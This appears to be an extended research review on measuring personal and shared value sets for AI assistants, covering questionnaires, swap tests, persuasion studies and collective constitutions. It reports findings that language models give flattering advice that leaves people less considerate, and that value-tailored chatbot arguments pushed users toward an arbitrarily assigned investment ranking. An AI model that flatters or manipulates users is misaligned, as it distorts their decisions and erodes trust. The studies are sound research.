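The questionnaire's reliability varies by value. Yun and colleagues report Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when people who agree with one item for a value also agree with the others. The median across the 19 values was 0.72, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.46 between items. Alpha was 0.88 for stimulation but only 0.18 for self-direction in thought, whose items correlated at about 0.07. These figures are rough because the sample was small, and alpha can be low just because nearly everyone gives similar answers. Still, a new method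 can't agree closely with a score whose items hardly agree with each other. Alpha also describes a single sitting, so it can't replace test-retest reliability.

### A model fills in the questionnaire

In the month-long study by Yun and colleagues, participants in their twenties chatted with "Day", a bot told to behave like a curious friend. Its basic instructions did not mention values. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then read each person's chats and answered the 57 items on their behalf.

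The model's rating was identical to the participant's 30.1% of the time and within one point 63.6% of the time. But two ratings picked at random on a six-point scale are within one point 44% of the time (16 of the 36 possible pairs), and real ratings cluster, which makes chance agreement more common. Weighted kappa corrects for this, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.01 to 0.48 across the 19 values and averaged 0.25. However, the published percentages fit 21 respondents rather than 20.

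The results for self-direction in thought show why correcting for chance agreement matters. The model came within one point of participants' ratings 75% of the time, but kappa was 0.01. Probably nearly all participants rated this value highly and the model did too, so its ratings were usually close even though it couldn't tell participants apart.

Agreement on the order of the values was moderate, with a rank correlation of about 0.58. As with repeated value sets, some of this agreement may reflect priorities that most people share, such as valuing being a reliable friend over owning expensive things. Comparing the model's profile of each person with someone else's questionnaire would show how much.

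The model also tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition. Yun and colleagues think it probably learned this bias from its training data. Correlations across people can hide this kind of bias. If a model adds one point to everyone's self-direction score, its scores will correlate with the questionnaire just as well, but an assistant that relies on them may prioritize independence for users who care more about tradition.

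Some errors arose because participants had not mentioned a topic. One man rated the security of his country 5 out of 6, but the model gave it 2 because he had never brought it up. Other errors came from reading too much into a remark. The model rated another participant's interest in wealth at 2 instead of 5, partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab. The model also failed on discriminant validity, because it confused different values. The questionnaire's "face" items concern public image and humiliation, but the model gave high scores to people who had described private embarrassment.

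At the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI systems can understand human values. When they chose blind between a chart of their own questionnaire answers and a chart of the model's answers, 15 preferred their own. The two results are compatible, and at least eight participants must have both agreed with the statement and preferred their own chart.

The 13 were expressing an opinion about AI in general, after a long interview in which they had read the model's explanations, so their answers don't show that the model understood them. The blind choice is more relevant, and guessing would produce a split at least this uneven only about 4% of the time. But with 20 people, the true preference for the questionnaire could be from 51% to 91%. The choice shows which chart seemed better, but not whether either was good. The comparison was also biased towards the questionnaire,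 because its chart summarised answers that participants had given themselves.

### Choices in 120 scenarios

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, compared questionnaire scores with choices. Their dataset, VALACT-15K, contains 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit. For each request, language models wrote an action to express each of Schwartz's ten broad values. In one request, a parent complains that their ex is taking their three-year-old to a new partner's house without discussing it first. The options include insisting on being consulted in future and reminding the ex of the family traditions they had agreed to uphold.

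The researchers recruited 55 Americans and kept the 47 who passed enough attention checks. Participants filled in a 40-item version of the questionnaire, then chose one of four options in each of 120 scenarios. Five of the scenarios were attention checks and five were repeats. Participants chose the same option on the repeats 69.4% of the time (guessing would give 25%). Their score for each value was how often they chose the option that expressed it.

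Questionnaire and scenario scores correlated at 0.41. Huang and colleagues interpret this as a gap between the values people declare and those they act on, but the correlation can't support that conclusion. It appears to be calculated from ten pairs of numbers, the average questionnaire score and average scenario score across all participants for each of ten values. If so, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.8. A correlation between averages also can't show whether people who value tradition more than others choose traditional actions more often.

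Correlating the scores person by person would answer that question, but the scores are noisy. Each participant saw a given value as an option in only about 43 scenarios. The researchers calculate that the estimate of how often a participant would choose that value could be off by as much as 15 percentage points, and this noise weakens correlations.

The options may also have differed in how sensible they were. The average choices of the participants and of ten language models correlated at 0.99, which suggests that some kinds of action were better advice than others. Someone can care deeply about tradition and still think that a lecture on family traditions would make things worse. Participants also chose what to do about a stranger's problem without having to do it, so the study compares two kinds of stated answer.

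### Different contexts, different rankings

A general questionnaire may also disagree with a value set because the value set concerns a particular context. In *Does Domain Change the Opinion of Individuals on Human Values?*, Obie, Shahin and colleagues (2021) had eight users of health apps rank ten general statements from the questionnaire, then ten about health apps. Each set had one statement per value. The general rankings fell into three types and the health rankings into two. Only two themes, security and success, appeared in both.

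However, the wording changed along with the context. The general statement for benevolence is about helping and caring for the people around you. The health version is a complaint about an app that sold a user's data and lied about closing the account. A participant who ranks these differently may care more about kindness than about data protection. The study also had only eight participants and no repeated rankings, so it is unclear how much of the difference was noise.

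Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *ValueCompass*, asked 112 people in seven countries which values an AI assistant should uphold in healthcare, education, shared writing or public finance, using the same list of 56 values for each scenario. They report that the answers differed between scenarios. But the number of ratings implies that each person rated only one scenario, so some of the differences may be between people rather than scenarios. The study also asked how an AI should behave, which may differ from what respondents value in their own lives.

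A better test would give the same people identically worded items about several contexts, then repeat one context to measure noise. If rankings differ more between contexts than between repetitions, context affects the rankings. Whether that effect is a nuisance depends on whether researchers accept Schwartz's definition of values or the contextual one. Marsh and colleagues argue that what researchers label "method" can be a meaningful part of what they are studying.

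### From stated values to conduct

Huang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's actions differed from their stated values because of the wish to look good and the demands of the situation. The strength of the connection may also depend on how important the value is, as the subtitle of a paper they cite suggests (*Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought? It depends on value importance*, 2022).

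Correlations with behaviour are weak partly because any single act has many causes. Suppose that two acts expressing the same value, such as volunteering one week and comforting a colleague the next, correlate at 0.10 across people, and that the shared value is the only reason they correlate. Even a perfect measure of the value would then correlate at √0.10 = 0.32 with either act. The average of 20 such acts has a reliability of (20 × 0.10) / (1 + 19 × 0.10) = 0.69, so a perfect measure would correlate with it at √0.69 = 0.83. A study that compares value sets with a single donation may therefore find a weak relation even if the value sets are excellent.

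Asking people what they would do is cheaper than observing them, but answers can change when nothing is at stake, which is known as hypothetical bias. For example, people may say they would give $5 of a $10 bonus to an environmental charity but give only $3 when the money is real. If everyone exaggerates in the same proportion, the hypothetical answers still rank people correctly and can be used to test a value set. If people who think of themselves as green exaggerate most, the hypothetical answers will agree with other self-reports more closely than real choices would. Researchers can check for this by making the choice real for a random half of participants and comparing how well the value sets predict the choices in each half.

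A study can include real choices at low cost if participants make ten decisions knowing that the researchers will carry out only one, chosen at random. To test the "Religious Adherence" card, a study could let people divide a bonus between a church's food bank and a secular one. Participants can't keep any of the money, so differences in income should matter less than if they were donating their own. Researchers still can't learn from small sums what people would do when a job or a friendship is at risk.

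Diaries cover more of a person's life. Researchers can message participants at random times over two weeks and ask what they did in the past hour, without mentioning values. They should also ask whether there was an opportunity to act, because someone who helped a colleague both times one needed help has behaved differently from someone who helped two times out of ten. But diaries are still self-reports, and keeping one may change what people do.

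Friends, partners or colleagues can fill in the questionnaire about the participant or report how often they have seen certain behaviour. They shouldn't see the value set before answering, and using two per participant lets researchers check whether they agree. Participants may nominate people who think well of them, and other people's ratings can differ sharply from self-ratings. In one study that Campbell and Fiske describe, officers and their subordinates rated the officers' leadership on 11 dimensions. The two groups' ratings of the same dimension correlated more strongly than all the ratings of different dimensions in only one case, and that correlation was just 0.29.

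### Which measure is wrong?

When a value set and a questionnaire disagree, the questionnaire may be the less accurate of the two. In the study by Yun and colleagues, one participant realised that she had misread some of the questionnaire items, and another said that Koreans tend to pick answers in the middle of the scale. Both preferred the model's chart. Sometimes neither measure is wrong. One woman rated caring for nature at 5 and the model rated it at 2, which she thought was fair because she cared about nature but wasn't doing much for it.

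Asking participants to settle a disagreement between the two measures works only if they haven't seen the model's reasons. One man who had never mentioned national security began to doubt his own answer when he read the model's explanation. Researchers can instead show people the items where the measures differ most, mixed with some where the measures agree, and ask them to reread and answer them all again.

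A third measure can also help if it uses a different method from the other two. In the invented table, friends' ratings of tradition correlate at 0.38 with the questionnaire and at 0.35 with the interview. The interview's correlation is lower, but each method may capture something the other misses. The questionnaire alone explains 0.38² = 14% of the variation in friends' ratings, and the two together explain 17%, so the interview adds about three percentage points. A method that agreed perfectly with the questionnaire would add nothing, and the questionnaire takes only about 20 minutes.

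## Does an AI system guided by the value set serve people better?

A value set can match a person's questionnaire answers and predict their judgements but still be of no use to them. If a value card is vague, a chatbot can follow it and give almost any advice. A more specific card is also useless if the chatbot ignores it or would have given the same advice without it.

For a value set to serve someone, it must change what the system does, and the change must make the person better off. Usually the person should also notice the change, although people can benefit from advice without seeing what is different about it. A study that measures only the final outcome can't explain a disappointing result, because the value set may have been vague, the system may have disregarded it, or the new behaviour may not have helped. Each step therefore needs its own measure:

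- to find out whether the system's behaviour changed, judges try to match replies to the value sets behind them;
- to find out whether the owner notices, the owner compares replies without knowing how the system produced them;
- to find out whether the owner is better off, researchers follow the decisions that the person makes and ask about them later.

### Does the system act on the value set?

Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested the first step by adapting a language model's advice to people's scores on Schwartz's 19 values. They used 152 real questionnaire profiles, chosen to differ as much as possible, and 1,501 generated dilemmas in which values conflict. For each dilemma, a language model rated the relevance of every value as 0, 0.5 or 1. The software multiplied this rating by the user's score for the value, measured relative to the user's average. It then prompted the chatbot to follow the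 two values with the highest products and to play down relevant values that the user ranked below average.

For example, a user might ask whether to accept a promotion that would leave less time for their children. Suppose the user scores +0.9 on caring, +0.3 on security and −0.4 on achievement, and the relevance ratings are 1, 0.5 and 1. Multiplying each score by its relevance rating gives 0.9, 0.15 and −0.4, so the chatbot would stress caring and security and give achievement little weight.

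Another model rated how strongly each reply expressed the relevant values, and the researchers correlated these ratings with the user's profile. The average correlation was 0.13 without personalisation, 0.29 when the chatbot received the whole profile, and 0.37 when it received only the selected values. A system may therefore use an accurate value set poorly if it receives the whole set at once. But selection accounts for only part of the gain, because the instruction to play down certain values also helped.

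Combining the selected values with extra training raised the correlation to 0.52, but the replies became less well argued, so a reply can fit someone's values better and still be worse advice. Their logic score fell from 4.0 to 3.4 out of 5 when rated by an automatic judge, and from 4.1 to 3.9 when rated by people.

To check the automatic ratings of values, Poole and Jahanbakhsh had 51 people read ten replies each, half from the ordinary model and half from the model with selected values in its prompt. The participants rated how strongly each reply expressed six values, which produced 510 evaluations and 3,060 ratings. Ratings of the target values rose from 4.44 to 4.62 on a six-point scale, a small gain (0.19 before rounding), while ratings of the other values barely changed. The ordinary replies already expressed the target values fairly strongly, which left limited room for improvement.

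These participants judged which values a reply expressed. The researchers avoided asking users whether a reply reflected their own values because the answer would also depend on other qualities of the reply. Judging the expressed values is a sensible way to test whether a chatbot follows its instructions, but it does not test whether the reply serves the person who asked.

A value set is also irrelevant to many requests. In a sample of real chatbot conversations, Poole and Jahanbakhsh found a conflict between values in 25% of requests for personal advice. If a value set improves only the replies to those requests, and people prefer the improved replies 70% of the time but are evenly split on the rest, the overall preference is 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 50% = 55%. Researchers should sort the requests by whether they involve a value conflict before anyone rates the replies, then report results for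 the two groups separately.

### The swap test

In a swap test, participants compare three replies to the same request without knowing how they differ. The system writes one reply using the participant's own value set, one using another participant's (a foil), and one using no value set. Participants should bring requests from their own lives where possible, because they can judge whether advice is useful to them better than whether it would be useful to a stranger.

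These invented results show how to interpret the two main comparisons.

| Prefer own to another person's | Prefer own to none | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 62% | The content of the participant's value set improves the replies. |
| 51% | 62% | Any value set improves the replies, perhaps by making them warmer or more detailed. |
| 65% | 50% | The system follows value sets, and the wrong one does harm, but the right one adds nothing to an ordinary reply. |
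| 51% | 50% | The system makes little use of the value sets, or they matter little for these requests. |

Researchers can measure how much individual tailoring matters in a group of participants by comparing a system guided by each participant's own values with one guided by the values of another person picked at random from the group. Picking someone with opposite values makes an effect easier to find but overstates its importance in ordinary use.

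Comparing a participant's own value set with another person's is a cleaner test than comparing it with no value set, because the system receives the same instructions both times. Removing the value set usually also removes the instructions to use it, which can affect the result. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had people talk to a chatbot about their relationships on five consecutive days. For one group, the chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations. On the first day there was nothing to summarise, yet this group was less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than a group without personalisation (d = −0.35). The researchers suggest that the extra instructions on how to personalise may explain the difference. A study of value sets can control for this by adding a fourth reply, for which the system receives the same instructions and a generic value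 set of the same length.

### Flattery, length and tone

People may prefer a reply because it praises them. A chatbot that knows a user cares about faith can begin by admiring their devotion. A swap test won't remove this advantage, because a chatbot given another person's value set would praise the wrong thing. Flattery can also leave people worse off. Akbulut and colleagues cite research in which language models gave more flattering advice than people did, and an experiment in which such advice made participants less willing to act considerately in conflicts with others.

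Researchers can test for the effect of flattery by adding a reply that the system writes without a value set but with instructions to agree with the participant and compliment them. If participants like this reply as much as the one guided by their values, flattery could explain both results. Researchers can also look for requests in which what a person first wants conflicts with their value set. For example, someone whose value set stresses honesty might ask for help hiding a debt from their partner. A flattering reply would help them hide it, while a reply guided by their value set would question the plan. If participants prefer the reply that questions them, they are responding to something other than agreement.

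Differences in length and tone need similar care, as with CoVal's rewritten answers. Using one model with one word limit helps, but a value set about compassion may still produce gentler prose than one about achievement. In a stricter, two-stage procedure, one copy of the model is given the value set and writes a recommendation with reasons. A second copy, without access to the value set, turns these notes into a reply of fixed length in a neutral tone. Judges then check that the rewriting hasn't removed the values along with the style.

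In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) varied a chatbot's style separately from the content of its arguments. They asked 240 Americans who had invested in the stock market to rank three anonymised companies, discuss them with the chatbot and rank them again. The chatbot's instructions had separate parts for the ranking it should defend, the order of its arguments, its style and the user's circumstances. For a random half of participants, the chatbot matched its style to their personality. For an independently chosen random half, it tied its arguments to their values and to facts such as their age, job and income. According to another language model's blind review of all the conversations, the chatbot used similar amounts of evidence in each condition.

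Matching the chatbot's style to participants had no reliable effect on their rankings. But this is weak evidence that style doesn't matter, because participants hardly noticed the difference. Their ratings of how well the style suited them rose only from 4.7 to 5.2 out of 7, whereas their ratings of how well the chatbot tailored the content rose from 3.4 to 5.6 when it used their circumstances. The share who changed their ranking was also higher with a matched style (53% against 41%), though not significantly so after correction for multiple tests.

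### What to ask participants

A preference between replies is only one possible outcome, and others can point in a different direction.

| Outcome | How to measure it | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | A blind choice between replies | The better-liked reply may be more flattering or better written. |
| Perceived alignment | A questionnaire about whether the system understands the user and acts accordingly | The system may only appear to understand. |
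| Trust | Ratings of the system's competence and honesty | People can trust a capable system that does not share their priorities. |
| Reliance | Whether people follow the advice or let the system act for them | People also follow bad advice. |
| Decision quality | How well the choice meets criteria that the person set beforehand | Good advice may give them reason to change the criteria. |
| Later regret | Whether they would make the same decision again | Luck affects how decisions turn out, and people defend their past choices. |

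*A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* provides a standard questionnaire for measuring perceived alignment. The researchers collected 1,429 items from earlier studies, reduced them to 274, and used ratings from seven experts to select 106. They recruited 673 people, of whom 601 passed the checks and finished. Each participant saw one of six scenarios and rated all 106 items from 1 to 5. After removing careless responses, the researchers found two groups of items that people tended to answer alike. A second sample supported this grouping after they dropped two weak or redundant items.

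| Factor | Statements, in paraphrase | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Value understanding (8 items) | The system understands how its actions affect me; grasps the meaning of our interaction; understands things as people do; can see things from my position; understands the world; has an identity like mine; knows why I prefer an action; realised that we approached the goal differently. | 0.890 |
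| Value manifestation (5 items, reverse-scored) | The system wants a different outcome from me; interpreted my input disappointingly; prefers an action I reject; led me away from what I wanted; produced a result that missed my aim. | 0.905 |

Each factor score is the average of its items, and the overall score is the average of the two factors. Both alphas are high, but all the understanding items are worded positively and all the manifestation items negatively. Someone who agrees with every statement will therefore score high on understanding and low on manifestation, so part of the split between the factors may come from the wording.

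None of the 13 statements mentions values, and plain mistakes lower the ratings on some of them. In one test, a travel assistant planned a budget trip to London, England, for some participants, and for others wrongly chose London, Ontario, and ignored the budget. The mistaken assistant scored 0.96 standard deviations lower on manifestation and 0.45 lower on understanding. The scale therefore detects poor service, whether or not a conflict of values caused it. The two factors also correlated with trust at 0.64 and 0.60. The scale is therefore most informative in a swap test, where the system's competence stays the same and only the value set changes.

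Participants in these studies watched or read about systems serving someone else, so the scale still needs testing with people who use a system themselves. Its developers also discuss using the scores to train AI systems, and warn that such a system may learn to appear understanding without being so.

### Recommendations and the reasons for them

A chatbot can follow a value set in what it recommends, in the reasons it gives, or in both. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* varied the two separately, using the questionnaire profiles of its 121 participants. One dilemma was whether to go to a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. A participant who scored higher on benevolence than on achievement saw replies from three chatbot advisers:

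- the fully aligned adviser recommended the party, because being there shows that you care;
- the decision-aligned adviser also recommended the party, but because turning up is good for your reputation;
- the reason-aligned adviser recommended staying at home, because you can't sustain a friendship if you overextend yourself.

Before the study, 42 other people made 408 judgements of candidate replies, and the researchers required at least 85% of judgements to identify the intended recommendation and value. This is a useful check that a value set has changed the advice as intended.

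Participants then said which adviser they would ask about a similar decision. They chose the reason-aligned adviser 40% of the time, the fully aligned one 31% and the decision-aligned one 29%. The researchers suggest that people may appreciate an alternative view when it appeals to their values.

A simpler explanation is that participants paid attention only to the recommendation. Only the reason-aligned adviser recommended the option that the participant's values did not favour, so anyone who liked that option had one adviser to choose, while anyone who liked the other option had two. On this explanation, 60% of participants would have preferred the option that their questionnaire favoured and divided almost evenly between the two advisers who recommended it. A fourth adviser, who recommended staying at home for the sake of the presentation, would help to distinguish the explanations. The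 researchers also inferred each participant's favoured option from the questionnaire, so some of those who chose the reason-aligned adviser may have agreed with its recommendation.

The preference for the reason-aligned adviser disappeared when participants chose advisers for new tasks, such as replying to an apology or screening job candidates. Participants declined to use any adviser 12% of the time when it would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message and 38% when it would act on their behalf. The third of participants with the strongest priorities, whose competing values differed most in importance, declined a draft 41% of the time, compared with 16% for the third whose values differed least. A value set offers the clearest guidance for people with strong priorities, but they may be the least willing to let a system use it. All these choices were hypothetical, and participants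 had not seen how the advisers would handle the new tasks.

### Changed decisions and unchanged ratings

The stock experiment shows why reliance is a poor measure of benefit. Rahman and colleagues assigned the chatbot one of the six possible rankings in rotation, regardless of what the participant wanted from an investment. When the chatbot tied its arguments to the participant's values and circumstances, 59.2% of participants changed their own ranking, compared with 35.0% when it did not. Participants also moved closer to the chatbot's ranking, even though it had not been chosen to fit their values.

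Participants' ratings of the chatbot barely reflected the change in their decisions. Tailoring had no significant effect on seven ratings, which covered the quality and correctness of the advice, the chatbot's intelligence and likeability, two kinds of trust, and willingness to use it again. For six of the seven, a further analysis suggested that any effect was smaller than 0.4 standard deviations. Participants did report feeling more influenced (5.20 against 4.46 out of 7), so they were partly aware of what had happened. The change in decisions would not have been visible from ratings alone, and researchers who measured only reliance might have wrongly concluded that the advice was better.

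The tailoring used both values and personal facts, so it is unclear how much the values contributed. A study of value sets could tailor the chatbot's arguments to values alone. For some participants, the chatbot would use the value set to argue for the option that best fits it, and for others, to argue for a different option. If participants follow both kinds of advice equally often, the value set is making the chatbot more persuasive without helping people choose what suits them.

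Decision quality is hard to measure when several choices are defensible, but researchers can judge each choice by the participant's own priorities. Before receiving advice, an investor might say that safety counts twice as much as growth. A company that scores 8 for safety and 4 for growth then totals 2 × 8 + 4 = 20, while one that scores 5 for safety and 7 for growth totals 17. Advice guided by the investor's value set should make them more likely to choose the first company than advice guided by somebody else's.

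### Repeated use and later regret

First impressions of personalised advice can also change. Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned participants to a chatbot without personalisation, one that received summaries of earlier conversations, or one that received a profile of the participant based on a long survey. The analysis included 992 participants, who completed all five daily conversations. In all three groups, participants rated the chatbot as more competent and useful over time and felt closer to it. The groups did not differ significantly in how fast these ratings rose, so without the unpersonalised chatbot for comparison, researchers could easily have attributed the increase to personalisation.

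Willingness to take the chatbot's advice changed differently over time. Participants whose chatbot had a survey profile started 0.39 points below the unpersonalised group, but their willingness rose by about 0.05 points more per day, which would close roughly half the gap over the four remaining days. A single session would therefore have exaggerated the difference, and even the five-day study can't show whether it would later disappear or reverse.

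After the study, participants with a survey profile were more comfortable asking human experts for advice, relative to asking a chatbot, than participants in the unpersonalised group. A system could score well on preference and trust but still serve people badly by making them less willing to consult anyone else.

Regret did not differ significantly between the groups, but participants answered that question right after the fifth session, when they had had little time to experience the consequences of any advice. A better test would contact them again after a month or more and ask what they had decided. Because a sensible decision can turn out badly, it would also ask whether they would decide the same way given what they knew at the time. Each participant would have to use only one version of the system until the follow-up, unlike in the blind comparison, because someone who has read three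 competing replies can't attribute a later decision to one of them.

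## Is a shared value set complete, and whom does it represent?

A value set that suits one person may be a poor guide for a chatbot used by millions, so a developer who wants one model for everybody needs a shared set, which means merging some values and leaving others out. Participants can judge whether a card describes them, but they can't tell from their own case whether a list of 85 cards represents a country. Researchers therefore have to test the whole set and examine whose answers went into it.

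### Four qualities of the set itself

A value set's coverage is the share of a group's important values in a given context that it contains. A set is distinct if its values differ from one another, and clear if different readers understand each value the same way. It fits its context if its values help with decisions in that context. On social media, for example, privacy matters more than physical health, and it refers more to control over one's data than to solitude.

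A longer list of values covers more, but its entries overlap more. A heading as vague as "wellbeing" covers nearly everything but gives a chatbot little guidance. A coverage figure therefore means little without the list's length and some evidence that its values are clear.

Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2021), in *Axies*, tested every quality except coverage. In their method, software shows each reader one written opinion at a time, choosing the one most different from those already shown. The reader notes the values behind each opinion and stops when new opinions add nothing more. A group of three readers then merges its lists, starting with the most similar pair of values. The opinions came from two Dutch consultations in spring 2020, one on lifting Covid-19 restrictions (59,461 opinions) and one on a municipality's energy policy (3,221). Six researchers who worked on values formed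 two groups, and each group made a list for each subject. The Covid lists had 11 and 9 values, and the energy lists had 14 and 13.

To test whether each list fit its context, two graduate students with a background in policy rated how useful each value would be to policymakers in each context, without being told which list it came from. They rated Covid values much higher for Covid policy than for energy policy, and energy values the reverse. The effect sizes were 0.88 and 0.82, on a scale where 1 means that every rating in one set exceeds every rating in the other. But this was an easy test, because a name like "Landscape preservation" reveals which list the value came from. The team later added a harder comparison, Schwartz's ten general values, and raters still found the context-specific lists more relevant to their own contexts.

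The researchers recruited 89 crowd workers to judge how clear and distinct the values were, and kept the 52 who passed enough attention checks. The average clarity rating was at least 4 out of 5 for 38 of the 47 values. Only "Distrust" averaged below 3, perhaps because its name doesn't suggest its stated goal that governments and large companies should not solve citizens' problems for them. The results for distinctness were weaker, with average ratings below 3 for 13 of the 91 pairs of Covid values and 38 of the 169 pairs of energy values.

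People can find a value clear and still disagree about what it means, so asking them to apply it reveals more than asking whether it is clear. In the later comparison, workers agreed more often about which opinions expressed a context-specific value than about which expressed one of Schwartz's values, although agreement was low for all the lists.

Liscio and colleagues also checked whether the two groups had produced consistent lists. Workers labelled the same 100 opinions using each list, and every value in one list shared at least one opinion with a value in the other. This standard is too lenient, because even randomly assigned values could easily meet it. If each value applied to ten opinions at random, any two values would have a 67% chance of sharing an opinion, and a value compared with nine or more others would almost certainly match at least one.

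Even two identical lists could both be incomplete, because similar researchers may overlook the same things. The method can also find only values that someone has written about. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,376 people took part in the energy consultation, but only 876 gave a reason for any of their choices. The energy lists therefore leave out any values that only the other 500 held.

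### Counting what is missing

The most direct test of coverage is to show the finished set to new people and count the values they say are missing. Before they see it, participants should write down what a good reply to each of several requests would take into account, since reading the set first may limit what they think of. They then read the set and name anything important that it lacks. Judges decide whether each suggestion is new or rewords a value already in the set.

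Suppose that 18 of 120 new participants name at least one value that the judges accept as missing. That is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 22%. It matters whether the 18 people all named the same value, which would be one serious omission, or 18 different ones. (How many interviews it takes to find such rare values is a question of sample size.)

The 15% of participants who report a missing value is probably too low, because people overlook omissions. Researchers can estimate how often this happens by removing a value that each participant in a separate group has just written about and counting how many notice. If 60% notice, and people notice real gaps about as often as these deliberate ones, the true share of participants with a missing value is closer to 15 / 0.60 = 25%.

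Coverage also depends on which situations people were asked about. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, let more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore choose questions they considered realistic, important in their culture and distinctive of it. Singaporeans chose questions about religion about two percentage points more often than the average of the four groups, and Chinese participants slightly favoured questions about family. Value priorities changed with the subject. Participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction in questions about law and rights (0.201 against 0.153), but much less in questions about personal life choices (0.115 against 0.361). A value set built from three questions that researchers picked may therefore be complete for those questions but have large gaps for others.

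### How merging hides disagreement

Suppose a terminally ill user asks a chatbot about stopping treatment, and 100 people rate how it should respond on a scale from 0 (only explain the options) to 10 (urge the user to continue). Half prefer 1, half prefer 9, and each accepts any response within two points of their preference. The average preference is 5, which nobody accepts.

The opposite can happen with written values. A model might merge the two positions into "treat the end of life with care", and both groups might endorse it because each reads its own view into it. Unlike acceptance rates, the test for fine-grained cards will reveal this problem, because the two groups will disagree about which of two replies the value favours.

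When a shared value set is specific enough for people to reject, each subgroup's acceptance rate is much more informative than the overall rate. In this invented example, 700 people belong to group A and 300 to group B.

| Shared value set | Group A accepts | Group B accepts | Overall | Lowest subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly group A's priorities | 95% | 20% | 72.5% | 20% |
| A compromise | 75% | 65% | 72% | 65% |

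The overall rates are almost equal, but most of group B finds the first set unacceptable. The lowest subgroup score shows this, provided that researchers choose the subgroups in advance and make them large enough. If 20 subgroups of 30 people all have a true acceptance rate of 70%, the lowest observed rate will be about 54% on average, by chance alone. Researchers should define subgroups by opinion as well as demographics, because two opposed camps may contain the same mix of ages and sexes.

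A group can accept a value set because nothing in it offends its members, even if the set contains nothing they care about. A study can therefore also measure whether every sizeable group strongly endorses at least one value in the set.

### Statements for equal shares of the population

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) turns a similar requirement into a formal rule called balanced justified representation. Its method produces a slate, a short list of statements that may contradict one another. The rule assigns each of the slate's *k* statements to an equal share of *n* people. The slate breaks the rule if a group of at least *n*/*k* people would all rate some other statement at or above a certain level and all rate their assigned statement below it. With five statements and 100 people, such a group needs at least 20 members.

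In August 2024, for a revised version of the paper, the researchers surveyed 100 US residents about abortion. GPT-4o predicted how participants would rate possible statements and helped to write five that would represent them. Another 100 people then rated those five statements and five others that GPT-4o had written from the same answers in a single step. The scale ran from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). The researchers divided the new participants into five equal groups in the way that gave the highest average rating for the assigned statements.

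| Result with 100 new participants | Full method | Single-step baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the assigned statement | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| Rated it "excellently" or "exceptionally" | 84 | 78 |
| Rated it less than "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Largest dissatisfied group found | 5 | 9 |

Testing the slate on new people is the right design, and few studies of shared value sets do it. But the 84% is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers used the participants' own ratings to assign the statements, so most people received one they already liked. The average rating over all ten statements was only 2.74. The same procedure also raises the baseline's score, and the full method was only six participants ahead of it.

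Neither slate broke the rule in this test, since both dissatisfied groups had far fewer than 20 members. However, the researchers looked for better alternatives only among the five statements on the other slate, and an untested statement might have attracted a larger group. For important decisions, they suggest also letting participants vote on one another's statements, and adopting the slate only if none of these reveals a violation. The rule also does not guarantee small groups any representation. The five dissatisfied participants preferred a statement that called for criminalising abortion in all cases, and even 19 people with that view would not have been entitled to one of the five statements.

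The follow-up paper *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) accounts for the length of statements. If nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite, a slate with two equally long statements gives a misleading picture of the group. The paper's version of the rule would give the majority's opinion nine tenths of the space.

Boehmer and colleagues tested the method on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on comments from 41 people about improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. In the Bowling Green test, 5% of the alternative statements they sampled revealed a violation, compared with 13% to 37% for four baselines. This is weaker evidence than the abortion survey because GPT-4o estimated how the reviewers and commenters would have rated the statements, and nobody asked them directly. Its estimates also correlated only weakly with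 those of a differently prompted GPT-4o that had helped to choose the statements. The researchers acknowledge that real ratings would be better but say that collecting them was infeasible for these datasets.

### How Collective Constitutional AI chose its principles

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how a project turned the votes of 1,002 US adults into a constitution. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The paper reports an average of 34 per person, but that is the average per submitted statement.) Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and anything a constitution could not achieve, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". This left 275 statements, so a typical participant voted on about one in seven.

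Software then divided participants into two opinion groups by their votes. A statement's score, called group-aware consensus, is the probability that a random member of one group agrees with it, multiplied by the same probability for the other group. If 95% of one group and 40% of the other agree, the score is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. The researchers included statements that scored at least 0.723. If both groups support a statement equally, just over 85% of each must agree for it to pass. No statement could pass with less than about 72% agreement in either group.

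This partly answers the objection in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) that the process involves a kind of majority rule. A simple majority was not enough, because either of the two groups could block a statement. But the formula protects only the groups that the software finds. A religious minority that made up 5% of each group could unanimously reject a statement without lowering its score much. The reported group sizes are also puzzling, since 708 and 386 add up to more than the number of participants.

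Selecting statements by consensus score removes those that divide the groups, so the constitution may contain little that anyone would object to but also little that a minority feels strongly about. A representative slate keeps opposed positions and shows how common they are. That makes it a better description of public opinion, but a developer would still have to decide what a single model should do when the statements conflict. The constitution's cutoff doesn't show how complete it is either, because the researchers chose 0.723 to get 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, so that they could compare models trained on each.

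The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias than the other model across nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. However, Huang, Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether it behaved as the public wanted. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on writing such constitutions, noted that researchers had yet to investigate how far such a model follows any particular principle. A follow-up could ask new participants to choose blind between replies from the two models and report the results for each opinion group.

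### What "representative" means

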